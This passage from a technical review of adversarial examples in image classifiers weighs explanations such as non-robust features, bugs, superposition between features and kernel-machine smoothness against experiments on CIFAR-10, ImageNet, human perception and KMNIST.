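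Engstrom and colleagues accepted these results. They said they had claimed only that fixing bugs won't make networks robust as long as the networks also use non-robust features, not that bugs can't cause adversarial examples or that the dataset is solely responsible. This claim is weaker than the paper's title suggests, but Nakkiran's experiments support it, because the perturbations that didn't transfer were also the ones from which a new network learned nothing. Engstrom and colleagues also argued that networks learn the non-robust features in the next-class dataset more readily than the visible ones. That holds for their data, but in Nakkiran's ℓ∞ experiment with PGD the visible features had more influence, by 40.4% to 23.7%.

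To estimate how common each kind is, Crawford and colleagues trained four more copies of each attacked network from different random starting weights. They scored each perturbation by how much it changed the copies' average output. A score of 0 means no change, which indicates a bug, and a score of 1 means a change as large as the difference between the outputs for two normal images, one from the original class and one from the target class. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, a sizeable share of the adversarial examples were bugs at small budgets, while most used non-robust features at larger budgets. Adversarial training protected against bugs, and perturbations had to reach about 32/255 before they could substantially change the features the robust network used.

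Bugs were also easier to undo. Crawford and colleagues applied random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes to adversarial examples made with a budget of 16/255. These changes restored the correct label for 85.7% of the examples built not to transfer, compared with 4.5% of ordinary PGD examples.

Their score counts any perturbation that transfers as feature use, but other explanations, such as shared linear directions, also predict transfer. The score also doesn't identify the source of the bugs, which could include interference between features inside the network.

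The distinction also applies to medical scans. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) compares the pixels that most influence two classifiers. In an adversarially trained network, these pixels follow the anatomy and change little under attack, while in an ordinary network they form noise-like patterns that a small perturbation alters.

### Are the features real if only one kind of training finds them?

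Li and colleagues argue that a real feature should help with more than classification. They compared supervised training with three methods that learn from images without labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar outputs for two altered copies of an image, masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches, and diffusion trains it to remove noise. Li and colleagues trained networks with each method on robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10, which they made with the filtering procedure. They then used labels to train a linear classifier on what each network had learned.

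They divided each accuracy by the accuracy that the same method reaches with normal images. The lowest ratio among the four methods was 0.79 for the robust images and 0.31 for the non-robust ones. At these ratios, a method with 80% accuracy with normal images would drop to about 63% with robust images and 25% with non-robust ones. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training.

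Their transfer results also support this. Adversarial examples transferred well between three architectures trained with labels, but poorly between training methods, even when the architecture was the same. An attack on the contrastive objective reduced classification accuracy only from 78.5% to 70.3%. But an attack on a simplified version of that objective reduced it to 33.2%, so the training methods aren't completely separate.

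The low ratios are compatible with non-robust features predicting the label. In the non-robust dataset, most visible content comes from the randomly chosen starting image and is unrelated to the label, whereas in the robust dataset it matches the label. A method that never sees labels will mostly learn the visible content, and a linear classifier can't recover a faint pattern that the network has discarded. Li and colleagues also didn't test the relabelled images, which provide the best evidence that non-robust features predict the label. Their results show that these features are much less useful to models trained for other objectives, which may help explain why people don't rely on them.

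### Do the perturbations influence people?

If the patterns are real properties of photographs, human vision might respond to them too. Researchers cannot compute an input gradient for a person, so they make perturbations that fool many networks at once and test whether these also affect people.

*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* reports such a test with 38 people. The researchers added a layer that imitates the blur of human peripheral vision to ten ImageNet networks, then designed perturbations to fool all ten at once. The perturbations changed pixel values by up to 32 brightness steps, so they were visible but left the object recognisable. Participants saw each image for about 63 milliseconds, followed by masking patterns, and chose between two labels, such as cat and dog. For the control images, the researchers flipped the perturbation upside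 down before adding it, which preserved its size and texture but made it almost harmless to networks.

Each participant worked with up to three pairs of classes. In 61 of the 91 combinations of participant and pair, accuracy was lower for the adversarial images than for the controls. Participants also saw images that neither label fit, such as an airplane perturbed towards "dog" when the choices were "cat" and "dog". They chose the targeted label more often than chance, which shows that the perturbation did more than make the image harder to see.

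In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report effect sizes for an experiment with the same design and numbers of participants. The adversarial images raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points over the controls (95% confidence interval). This is a medium-sized effect, with a Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation) of 0.66. In a cat-and-dog version without a time limit, the error rate was 13.5% for adversarial images and 8.9% for controls, with a d of 0.45. Veerabadran and colleagues acknowledge that perturbations this large may work partly by hiding important details.

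They therefore ran three experiments with smaller perturbations, of 2 to 16 brightness steps, and no time limit. Each had almost 400 participants, who saw two versions of the same photograph and chose the one that looked more like a given class. In one experiment, both versions might show an omelette, with one perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". Participants saw the same pair for both questions, "Which looks more like a cat?" and "Which looks more like a truck?", so a general preference for one version couldn't explain the result.

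Averaged over all perturbation sizes, people chose the version the networks favoured 3 to 5 percentage points more often than chance in one experiment and 5 to 7 points more often in the other two. At 2 brightness steps, the smallest size, the effect was statistically reliable but small (d between 0.18 and 0.20). In the experiment with two target classes, people's choices matched perturbations of this size on 52% of trials. A network that Veerabadran and colleagues hadn't used to make the perturbations matched them on 85.3%, which is about 18 times as far above chance.

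Earlier studies tested instead whether people can guess the labels that networks give to strange or visibly altered images. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people often could. Dujmović and colleagues, in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that agreement between people and networks was weak and fell almost to chance once they controlled for the choice of images and labels. They attributed much of the remaining agreement to educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. This criticism applies less to the experiments with paired photographs, where both versions have the same obvious content.

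The human experiments support the claim that some perturbations contain information about the target class, since a quirk of one network should not influence people in a predictable direction. But the experiments tested only perturbations that fool many networks, which are the least likely to be bugs. The influence could also come from faint robust features, as in Goh's leakage result. The 2018 researchers noticed that their perturbations disrupted edges and altered textures, and Veerabadran and colleagues found that people were more responsive to perturbations with stronger edges. If people are responding to these changes, their small shifts in judgement are not evidence that they can see non-robust features. The experiments do show that people and networks respond to some of the same faint signals, but networks give them far more weight, so the difference between them is partly one of degree.

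## Fifth explanation: features interfere when a network packs them together

Faint predictive patterns can't explain the perturbations that Nakkiran built to fool one network and no other. The quirks they exploit may come from superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so that their directions overlap. A feature here is a property that the network represents internally, such as fur or a wheel, whether or not it predicts the label. Because the directions overlap, an attacker can change one feature's score by slightly changing many others.

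### Three features in two dimensions

The output of a layer is a vector h with one entry per unit. The explanation assumes that each feature i has a direction vᵢ in this space, and that h is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the feature's strength aᵢ. To read feature j, the next layer takes the dot product of h with vⱼ. If every direction has length 1, the result is

score of j = vⱼ·h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vᵢ·vⱼ), summed over every other feature i.

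The sum is the interference. It is zero if all the directions are at right angles to each other, but a d-dimensional space has room for only d such directions.

Three features in two dimensions therefore have to overlap. If they are equally common and equally important, the best arrangement is a triangle, with 120 degrees between each pair and an overlap of cos 120° = −0.5. An input with only feature 1 active, at strength 1, gets the scores 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU sets the two negative scores to zero, so the output matches the input exactly. Suppose an attacker leaves feature 1 alone and raises features 2 and 3 to 0.2 each. Each lowers the score of feature 1 by 0.1, so it falls to 0.8. The other two scores are −0.4, so the ReLU sets them to zero and the output doesn't show the two features that changed.

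In the triangle, this can't change which feature has the highest score, because every score is 1.5 times the feature's own strength minus half the total strength. The highest-scoring feature can change only if the overlaps are uneven. For example, if four features lie at the points of a compass, east and west overlap by −1 and east and north by 0. When east has strength 1, north 0.9 and the others 0, east scores highest. Raising west from 0 to 0.15 cuts east's score to 0.85 and leaves north's at 0.9. The classifier now outputs "north", although east is still the strongest feature in the input.

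When many features overlap with a target, an attacker can change its score by moving each feature only slightly. If 1,000 features each overlap with the target by 0.05, and the attacker moves each of them by 0.01 in the harmful direction, the target's score changes by 0.5. This is the dot product from the linear explanation, with features in place of pixels. If k directions spread evenly over d dimensions, the squares of one direction's overlaps with all k, including itself, add up to k/d. The best attack of a given ℓ2 length therefore moves a feature's score √(k/d) times as far as a change of the same length to that feature alone. This factor is 1.22 for the triangle and 2.24 for 100 features in 20 dimensions.

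Normal images rarely cause this much interference, because each contains only a few of the features that the network can represent. Training can favour packing in extra features because the interference is small on average, even when it is severe in the worst case.

### Toy models in both directions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) first linked superposition to robustness in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained small networks to squeeze a list of made-up features through a narrow layer and then reconstruct it. With five features and two dimensions, the features a network stored depended on how often each one was present. When features were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

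Elhage and colleagues then attacked these networks with perturbations of up to 10% of the average input's length. As superposition formed, vulnerability more than tripled, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension. The arithmetic above predicts this for a loss that squares errors, since the square of √(k/d) is k/d. They point out that packing can remain the best strategy even with unlimited data, so the vulnerability doesn't come from overfitting. But they hesitated to say how much of the problem in real networks comes from superposition.

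Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, went further and proposed that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. They trained 30 toy networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions, and varied how often each feature was present, from always to 10% of the time. Rarer features led to more superposition, and networks with more superposition were more vulnerable. Vulnerability dipped at one point, where the features formed opposite pairs, so each overlapped with only one other.

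Changing how often features occur also changes the test inputs, so this comparison isn't perfectly controlled. Gorton and Lewis argue that this biases the comparison against their result, because inputs with fewer features present activate fewer ReLUs that an attack can use.

They also tested the opposite direction by training the toy networks on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs. This reduced the number of features per dimension, and in the pair of networks they compared in detail, features overlapped half as much on average in the robust one. However, the robust networks often withstood attacks better than their remaining superposition would predict. Gorton and Lewis conjecture that some arrangements of features are safer than others. Elhage and colleagues had also tried adversarial training, and needed attacks of 80% of the input's length to remove superposition completely.

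### Sparse autoencoders on ImageNet networks

Nobody knows the true list of features in a real image network, so Gorton and Lewis measured superposition indirectly. They used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that learn to rebuild a layer's output as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. More superposition should make this harder, because there are more features to find and they are harder to tell apart. Gorton and Lewis trained the autoencoders on ResNet-18 networks adversarially trained on ImageNet with ℓ2 budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. (The layer widths they list, 256 to 2,048, are those of the larger ResNet-50, so one of the two must be wrong.) The autoencoders rebuilt the more robust networks' outputs more accurately, whether they could use 8, 16 or 32 directions at a time.

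They write that they have no hypothesis for what else could lower the error, but reduced use of non-robust features plausibly could. Adversarial training discourages a network from using these features, so its outputs may vary in fewer directions, and a sum of 32 directions would then fit them better. In that case, the network has become robust by ignoring non-robust features, and the reduced crowding is a side effect.

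The same autoencoders show that attacks can activate extra features. In the last stage of the network, clean images activated 126 features on average, PGD examples 351, and examples from the fast gradient sign method only 128. Interference predicts the increase under PGD, but so does any account in which attacks produce unusual inputs, since the autoencoder learned its dictionary from clean images. Gorton and Lewis give no figures for random noise of the same size, which would help distinguish these explanations.

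### A classifier with a bottleneck

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) built a toy classification task. Each input x lists amounts of evidence for k classes, most of them zero, and the correct class is the one with the largest total. A linear network compresses the input to m dimensions, h = Wₑx, then computes a score w_c·h for each class c. Because the rule for the correct class is known, they could check after each attack that the true class hadn't changed.

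To turn class s into class t, an attacker has to raise (w_t − w_s)·Wₑδ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the best perturbation of a given ℓ2 length points along

δ ∝ Wₑᵀ(w_t − w_s).

The evidence for any third class changes in proportion to that class's overlap with w_t − w_s, even if the class is unrelated to s or t. Stevinson and colleagues compared this prediction with the perturbations that PGD found. The average cosine similarity was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions, while random directions gave 0.00.

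This agreement is less informative than it looks because the network is linear, so the formula is the gradient of the score difference, and PGD follows gradients. An independent replication in 2026 kept running PGD after the first wrong answer and got a cosine of 1.00 in all three cases. Attacks also matched the formula when the bottleneck was wide enough to avoid superposition, but they failed to change the answer.

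The better evidence comes from varying the number of classes per dimension. The table gives robust accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.2.

| Classes per dimension | 2 dimensions, Stevinson and colleagues | 2 dimensions, replication | 5 dimensions, Stevinson and colleagues | 5 dimensions, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% | 100% | 92.0% | 97.3% |
| 2 | 75.8% | 79.5% | 87.2% | 70.5% |
| 3 | 31.0% | 50.4% | 59.0% | 50.6% |
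| 4 | 11.1% | 18.7% | 33.5% | 30.1% |

Both sets of results fall steadily as classes crowd together. They differ in size partly because the replication trained four times as long and used random restarts, which the original paper describes but its released code lacks. Stevinson and colleagues also concluded that a wider bottleneck helps at the same level of crowding. The replication doesn't clearly support this, since the wider network did worse at two classes per dimension and about the same at three.

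### Why some attacks transfer

Rotating all of a network's internal directions together leaves every overlap unchanged, so two networks with the same overlaps have the same best perturbations, even if their weights look different. Stevinson and colleagues tested whether the data determine the overlaps. They trained ten networks, with seven classes and two dimensions, on each of three kinds of data and tried each network's adversarial examples on the others:

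- When evidence for different classes occurred independently, the networks arranged the classes differently and 5% of attacks transferred.
- When classes came in pairs whose evidence appeared together, 33% transferred.
- When the classes formed a ring and neighbours tended to appear together, nearly every network learned the same arrangement and 98% transferred.

The replication showed the same trend. It also showed that when the bottleneck was narrow, paired classes collapsed onto nearly the same direction, although theory had suggested they would move to right angles.

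This could explain the 2013 transfer between MNIST networks that shared no training images, because both halves of the data contain the same correlations between strokes. Interference specific to one network would also produce perturbations like Nakkiran's. The explanation fits the results from Ilyas and colleagues' relabelled images less directly. If a perturbation changes a prediction to "frog" by slightly altering unrelated features, a new network that learns to associate those features with frogs should get no better at classifying normal images, but theirs did.

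### Image networks with a bottleneck

The replication covered only the toy classifier, so the evidence for real images still comes from Stevinson and colleagues. They trained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small patches, and inserted a bottleneck of 2 to 10 dimensions before the final layer. For each successful attack on CIFAR-10, they measured how much the perturbation changed the scores of the eight classes other than the source and target. They then correlated these changes with the changes predicted from the overlaps between class directions. In one example, an attack that changed the prediction from "truck" to "car" also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the one for "horse", as predicted.

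| Bottleneck dimensions | Average overlap between classes | Correlation with prediction | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The correlation fell in the same way on three other datasets and in two other architectures. One of the architectures, a ResNet-50, had a clean accuracy of 94.5% even with two dimensions, so poor accuracy doesn't explain the pattern.

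But a narrow bottleneck almost guarantees a high correlation. The final layer is linear, so the direction in which h moves determines how all ten scores change relative to each other. In two dimensions, there are few ways to move towards one class and away from another. The correlation describes how an attack acts through the last layer, but doesn't show that preventing this would make the network safer.

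The last column suggests that it wouldn't be. With ten dimensions for ten classes, the class directions hardly overlap, and in the toy task this made attacks fail. Here, robust accuracy rises by only about two percentage points, and the share of correctly classified images that survive the attack falls from 20% to 15%. Stevinson and colleagues use these figures to argue that low capacity doesn't explain the vulnerability, because accuracy on blurred and noisy images improved with width, from 50% to 77%. That argument is fair, and the figures are also the best evidence against overlap between classes as the main cause. But robust accuracy this low might hide a difference that a smaller attack budget would reveal. Overlap in earlier layers, which the bottleneck doesn't control, could also make the network vulnerable.

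Stevinson and colleagues also produced the effect without a bottleneck. Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 2.0 cut the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. They warn that ordinary regularisation may create vulnerabilities in this way, but the experiment measured the correlation, not robust accuracy.

### Could interference be the main cause?

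Superposition can't be necessary for adversarial examples, because the linear MNIST classifiers of 2013 had them even though ten class directions can fit in 784 dimensions without overlapping. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient, and they expect attacks to use whichever weakness requires the smallest perturbation.

The size of the interference effect is also in doubt. A ResNet-18 for ImageNet computes scores for 1,000 classes from 512 dimensions, so if the class directions were evenly spread, interference would make an attack on one score about 1.4 times as effective. That is far too little to explain perturbations that people can't see. Gorton and Lewis reply that interference compounds, because each layer passes its corrupted features to the next. With five features per dimension in each of eight layers, the factor could reach √5 to the eighth power, or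 625. Like the 2013 Lipschitz bound for AlexNet, this estimate assumes that the worst cases in all the layers occur together.

Adversarial training can't show whether superposition makes networks vulnerable, because it also reduces a network's slopes, moves its decision boundary away from the images and makes it rely less on non-robust features. Any of these changes could produce the robustness that Gorton and Lewis associate with less superposition. A direct test would reduce superposition throughout a real image network without changing anything else, and then attack the network. As they acknowledge, no one has a method for doing this.

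### If most neurons have one job

Part of the original case for superposition was that single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that researchers misread this evidence. Much of it came from InceptionV1, another name for GoogLeNet, the network in the panda example. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after changes to the architecture, with the same size and training data. Cammarata also estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately.

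Other studies of language models have similar findings. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what each neuron adds to the model's output and found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, describe neurons as sparse and predictable units. Owen Lewis, a co-author of the second paper, had proposed superposition as the primary cause of adversarial examples a year earlier.

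Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a language model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder. This weakens one part of the premise. If neurons are already the network's features, a hidden layer has no more features than neurons, and the dictionary is a less obvious standard for measuring superposition.

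But a neuron with one job can still interfere with others, because interference depends on the direction in which it writes its output. Stevinson and colleagues' vision transformer has 12 layers with 1,536 neurons each, and all 18,432 write into the same 384 dimensions, so their output directions can't all be at right angles even if each neuron has only one job. The typical overlap between two of them must be at least 0.05, the value in the example with 1,000 small nudges. The neuron studies also examine ordinary inputs, and Cammarata's estimate focuses on strong activations. An attack can add up many weak effects in combinations that ordinary inputs never produce.

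The number of neurons active at once therefore matters, as well as how clean they are. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to Cammarata, reports that larger language models need a smaller share but a larger number of their neurons for each word or word fragment. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest.

Comparing the two versions of InceptionV1 tests this explanation more directly for images. They have the same size and training data, but one has tangled neurons in its last layer and the other has clean ones. If networks are fragile because their neurons are tangled, the clean version should be much harder to fool.

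## Are kernel machines really more robust?

A kernel machine has no trained hidden layers in which features could end up too close together or through which errors could compound. Szegedy and colleagues contrasted deep networks with kernel methods in 2013, but they never tested a kernel machine. If kernel machines are also easy to fool, that contrast is wrong or at least incomplete. Later studies report conflicting results, partly because an attack designed for networks can fail on a kernel machine even when there are adversarial examples close to the input.

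### Attacks on support vector machines

In 2014, Shalizi suggested that someone look for adversarial examples for a support vector machine. Biggio, Corona and colleagues had already done so in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017), first published in 2013. They used gradient descent to lower a classifier's score while limiting the total change to the input. They trained a linear support vector machine on 100 images of 3s and 7s, then altered a 3 until the machine labelled it 7. The brightness changes could total at most 5,000 steps, an average of about six per pixel.

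A linear machine is a poor test of the smoothness assumption because its kernel is a dot product, which doesn't decrease with distance. The paper's other experiment included Gaussian kernels. The task was to detect malicious PDF files from counts of about 100 keywords, and the attacker could add keywords but not remove them. Five to ten additions got almost every malicious file past a linear support vector machine. A Gaussian one was harder to evade, but it also missed more malicious files as the attacker added more keywords.

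A neural network with one hidden layer seemed much more robust than either, the opposite of what we would expect from the 2013 contrast. But its output was nearly flat far from the decision boundary, so the attack's gradient descent stopped after a few steps. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that moved each file towards known legitimate ones, the attack evaded the network more often.

Goodfellow and colleagues found evidence in favour of local models when they attacked a radial basis function network, which resembles a Gaussian kernel machine except that its centres need not be training examples. The network misclassified 55.4% of the altered MNIST digits, fewer than the linear classifier or the maxout network did. Its average confidence in those wrong answers was only 1.2%, far below that of the other two models. (With ten classes, confidence can fall below 10% only if the scores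 don't have to add up to one.) Far from every centre, all the units respond weakly, so the network's confidence is low for every digit. Rejecting low-confidence answers would catch most of these errors, but the attack still changed the label for more than half of the digits.

Han and Rubinstein (2017), in *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, found that an attack's success rate can depend almost entirely on the kernel's length scale, σ. They trained Gaussian support vector machines on MNIST and counted an attack as successful if it changed the label within 30 steps. With σ at about 3.2, the usual gradient attack succeeded on about 92% of digits, and clean accuracy was 87%. With σ = 1, the attack succeeded on only 24% and clean accuracy was 94.8%, so the shorter length scale seemed to improve robustness without reducing accuracy.

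Most of that robustness was due to the attack's weakness. The usual attack lowers the score of the top-scoring class. In a Gaussian machine, moving away from all the training examples lowers every score, so the same class can remain on top. With a short length scale, the gradient also almost vanishes in the gap between classes. Han and Rubinstein therefore followed the gradient of f₁/f₂, the ratio of the two highest scores. This attack succeeded on every digit they tested, at every length scale they tried from about 0.2 to 7, including σ = 1. The changes to an image's pixel values added up to about 18 on average, slightly less than the 19 to 21 needed for linear machines.

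The ratio attack works less well when the second-highest score is negative. On USPS, another set of handwritten digits, it succeeded 71.2% of the time, compared with 38.2% for the usual attack. It also can't be used with two classes, because one score is then the negative of the other. Han and Rubinstein had found the same apparent robustness in two-class machines, so the evidence for their result still comes from the weaker attack.

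Perturbations also transferred between kernel machines. Han and Rubinstein trained five Gaussian-kernel machines on separate sets of 10,000 digits, and perturbations made for one fooled the others 65% to 72% of the time. Like the 2013 networks that shared no training images, these machines must have learned something in common from the data.

### Networks that are kernel machines

Theory offers another way to test the contrast, because some neural networks behave as kernel machines. When gradient descent adjusts a network's weights w to change its output at a training image x′, the output at every other image x changes too. For a small step, the change is proportional to

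Θ(x, x′) = ∇_w f(x) · ∇_w f(x′),

where ∇_w f(x) lists how the output at x responds to each weight. This is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). It is an inner product of two vectors, so it satisfies the definition of a kernel, with ∇_w f(x) as the map φ.

For example, when a network has one hidden layer of ReLUs and only the weights into that layer are trained, Θ(x, x′) is, up to scaling, the dot product of the two images times the share of hidden units active for both. In a very wide network, that share falls linearly with the angle between the images. The kernel therefore has a sharp point at zero distance, as the Laplacian kernel does. For small perturbations, a function's norm under this kernel limits the change in its output only in proportion to the square root of the perturbation's size.

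In an ordinary network, Θ changes as the weights move. In an infinitely wide one with suitable starting weights and a small learning rate, the weights barely move and Θ stays fixed. Theorists call this lazy training. Training with squared error then leads to the function

f(x) = Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ y,

plus whatever the untrained network computed, where X stands for the training images and y for their labels. This is kernel regression with no penalty on the norm.

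Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, used this formula to compute fast gradient sign perturbations from only the architecture and the training data, without training a network. They then trained wide two-layer networks with a small learning rate on MNIST and on CIFAR-10 cars and airplanes. Throughout training, the kernel's loss gradients pointed in nearly the same direction as the networks' gradients. The kernel's perturbations lowered the networks' accuracy about as much as perturbations made from the networks themselves, and both eventually brought robust accuracy to 0%.

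The kernel also gives a precise meaning to robust and non-robust features. The matrix Θ(X, X) has eigenvectors vᵢ with eigenvalues λᵢ, and the trained function splits into one part per eigenvector:

f⁽ⁱ⁾(x) = λᵢ⁻¹ Θ(x, X) vᵢ (vᵢ · y).

Tsilivis and Kempe treated each part as a feature, and measured its usefulness by its accuracy on new images and its robustness by its accuracy under attack. Features with the largest eigenvalues tended to be robust. In the CIFAR-10 task, one of these features seemed to follow an image's dominant colour and another its horizontal edges. Many features with smaller eigenvalues also predicted the label, but an attack could reverse their predictions, and they looked like noise to people.

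Gradient descent learns the features with large eigenvalues first, so it adds the fragile ones late. The same order appears in the norm, which for this function is

‖f‖² = Σ (vᵢ · y)² / λᵢ.

Fitting part of the labels with a small-eigenvalue feature therefore requires a large norm. This suggests that relying on non-robust features and having a large norm are much the same thing, though the formula alone doesn't prove it. But Tsilivis and Kempe could not get both useful accuracy and robustness from kernel machines built on the robust features alone.

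Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, proved that networks with random initial weights remain vulnerable to small perturbations after lazy training. They studied networks with one hidden layer of m ReLUs, which Bubeck and colleagues had attacked without training, and scaled the images to length 1. Random weights give such a network a small output and a steep input gradient, so a short step flips the output's sign. Lazy training moves each unit's incoming weights by at most C/√m, for some constant C. Even if all m units move that far, the output changes by at most (1/√m) · m · C/√m = C. The gradient, which has a length of about 20 for MNIST's 784 pixels, also changes by only a constant amount. A step along it with a length on the order of 1/√d, where d is the number of pixels, therefore still flips the sign.

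With high probability, this holds for every network whose weights are within that distance of their initial values, regardless of the training method. Even adversarial training can't help unless it moves the weights further. For any data of length 1, the error rate under attack is at least 90%.

The theorem applies only to widths between d^2.4 and a constant times exp(d^0.24). If that constant is 1, no width qualifies until d reaches about three million, so for ordinary images the evidence comes from experiments. Wang and colleagues report a sharp drop in robust accuracy near the predicted perturbation size. They also found that networks became more robust when the weights could move further from their initial values.

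The steep gradient in this proof comes from the untrained network's random function, to which lazy training adds a kernel machine, so the theorem is weak evidence of how fragile the kernel machine would be on its own. Tsilivis and Kempe's experiments provide more direct evidence because their perturbations came from the kernel machine alone. The experiments show that a network can behave as a kernel machine and still have no robustness.

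### A broad comparison in 2026

*Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) compared well-tuned kernel machines with networks on several datasets, which none of the work above had done, and concluded that kernel machines are more robust. The closest earlier work, a 2021 MIT thesis by T. T. Wang, had found that support vector machines with linear and Gaussian kernels were no more robust than networks.

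The study compared Gaussian and Laplacian kernel machines with fully connected networks, a small convolutional network called LeNet and a much larger one called WideResNet. The kernel machines were trained with three losses: squared error (kernel ridge regression), the hinge loss of support vector machines, and the cross-entropy loss that networks normally use (kernel logistic regression). Three of the datasets contain 28 by 28 greyscale images: FashionMNIST (clothing), KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters) and QMNIST (an extension of MNIST). The study also used SVHN (photographs of house numbers), parts of CIFAR-10 and three tabular datasets.

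For each type of kernel machine, the researchers chose the version with the best clean accuracy on validation data. They attacked it with 100-step PGD and with the first attack in AutoAttack, and reported the lower of the two accuracies. The table gives PGD results for models trained without attacks.

| Model | FashionMNIST, clean | FashionMNIST, 8/255 | KMNIST, clean | KMNIST, 8/255 | KMNIST, 20/255 |
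|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet | 93.6% | 0.0% | 98.6% | 95.0% | 30.7% |
| LeNet | 90.5% | 26.9% | 95.5% | 87.3% | 57.6% |
| Ridge regression, Laplacian | 90.3% | 66.3% | 92.6% | 86.7% | 69.5% |
| Support vector machine, Laplacian | 90.0% | 69.1% | 90.5% | 82.9% | 60.4% |
| Support vector machine, Gaussian | 89.6% | 50.7% | 93.1% | 83.0% | 49.5% |
| Logistic regression, Laplacian | 88.2% | 73.0% | 92.3% | 85.1% | 62.6% |

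The FashionMNIST results are the best evidence for the 2013 contrast. Laplacian ridge regression has almost the same clean accuracy as LeNet, but its robust accuracy at 8/255 is 39 percentage points higher. On KMNIST, however, both convolutional networks are more accurate than all these kernel machines at 8/255, and the Laplacian machines overtake them only under larger perturbations. The Gaussian support vector machine is less accurate than LeNet even at 20/255. Kernel machines can lose accuracy more slowly as the perturbation budget grows, but a network that starts with higher accuracy may be the better choice at the budget that matters.

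The most striking result is on KMNIST, where Gaussian kernel logistic regression kept 73.4% accuracy under perturbations of 40/255. A LeNet and a fully connected network, both trained on attacked images, kept 28.0% and 20.1%, and Gaussian ridge regression kept 12.5%. (For the Gaussian support vector machine, the paper gives 16.2% in the text and 3.9% in a table.) Yadav and colleagues had trained the two networks against perturbations of up to 16/255, so the perturbations in this test were two and a half times as large.

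They also estimated the smallest successful perturbation for each of 423 KMNIST images. For the median image, the estimate was nearly twice as large for logistic regression as for the adversarially trained networks.

Some of this robustness came with a loss of accuracy on clean images. Gaussian logistic regression classified 87.0% of clean FashionMNIST images correctly, compared with 90.5% for LeNet. On QMNIST the figures were 97.5% and 98.9%.

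The machines that scored 73.4% and 12.5% use the same kind of kernel, so the choice between kernels and networks cannot explain the gap. The loss and the way it was minimised are obvious candidates. Ridge regression solves for its weights exactly, while logistic regression takes gradient steps. If those steps end early, the machine learns mainly the large-eigenvalue features that Tsilivis and Kempe found to be robust, and its clean accuracy is lower. This explanation fits the results, but Yadav and colleagues did not test it.

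They also developed a form of adversarial training for kernel machines. Exact adversarial training on inputs is difficult because the worst perturbation depends on the function in a complicated way. With two classes and an ℓ∞ budget of ε, they instead minimise

Σ loss(f(xᵢ)) + ε Σ ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖₁ + (λ/2)‖f‖²,

where ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖₁ adds up the absolute values of the input gradient's entries. That sum is how fast the output can change, to first order, when every pixel value moves in the worst direction. A similar method for ten classes gave Gaussian logistic regression a clean accuracy of 88.4% on KMNIST and a robust accuracy of 82.4% at 20/255. Training took about 24 hours, compared with about 30 seconds for the ordinary version.

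### Colour photographs and tables

The advantage shrinks or disappears on colour photographs. For CIFAR-10, Yadav and colleagues compared models only on five two-class problems, such as airplanes versus frogs. Kernel machines beat fully connected networks on four of them, by at most 4 percentage points. LeNet was about as robust as the kernel machines under ℓ2 attacks and more robust under ℓ∞ attacks. On SVHN, Laplacian ridge regression and a fully connected network were about equally robust.

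Results on tabular data were mixed. On census data, a fully connected network kept 64.2% accuracy at the smallest perturbation budget, while ridge regression kept 51.2%. On bank marketing data, ridge regression was more accurate at every budget, with 85.9% against the network's 64.6% at the largest.

Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that they chose simpler datasets, on which kernel machines can compete with networks. But the 2013 claim was most striking for ImageNet, and testing a kernel machine that recognises photographs poorly can't show whether smoothness would protect one that recognises them well.

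### Could the attacks have missed something?

The attacks come from research on neural networks, so tests that use them may overestimate the robustness of kernel machines. Yadav and colleagues list this as a limitation but think it is unlikely, because they expect kernel machines to have smooth losses that gradient attacks can follow.

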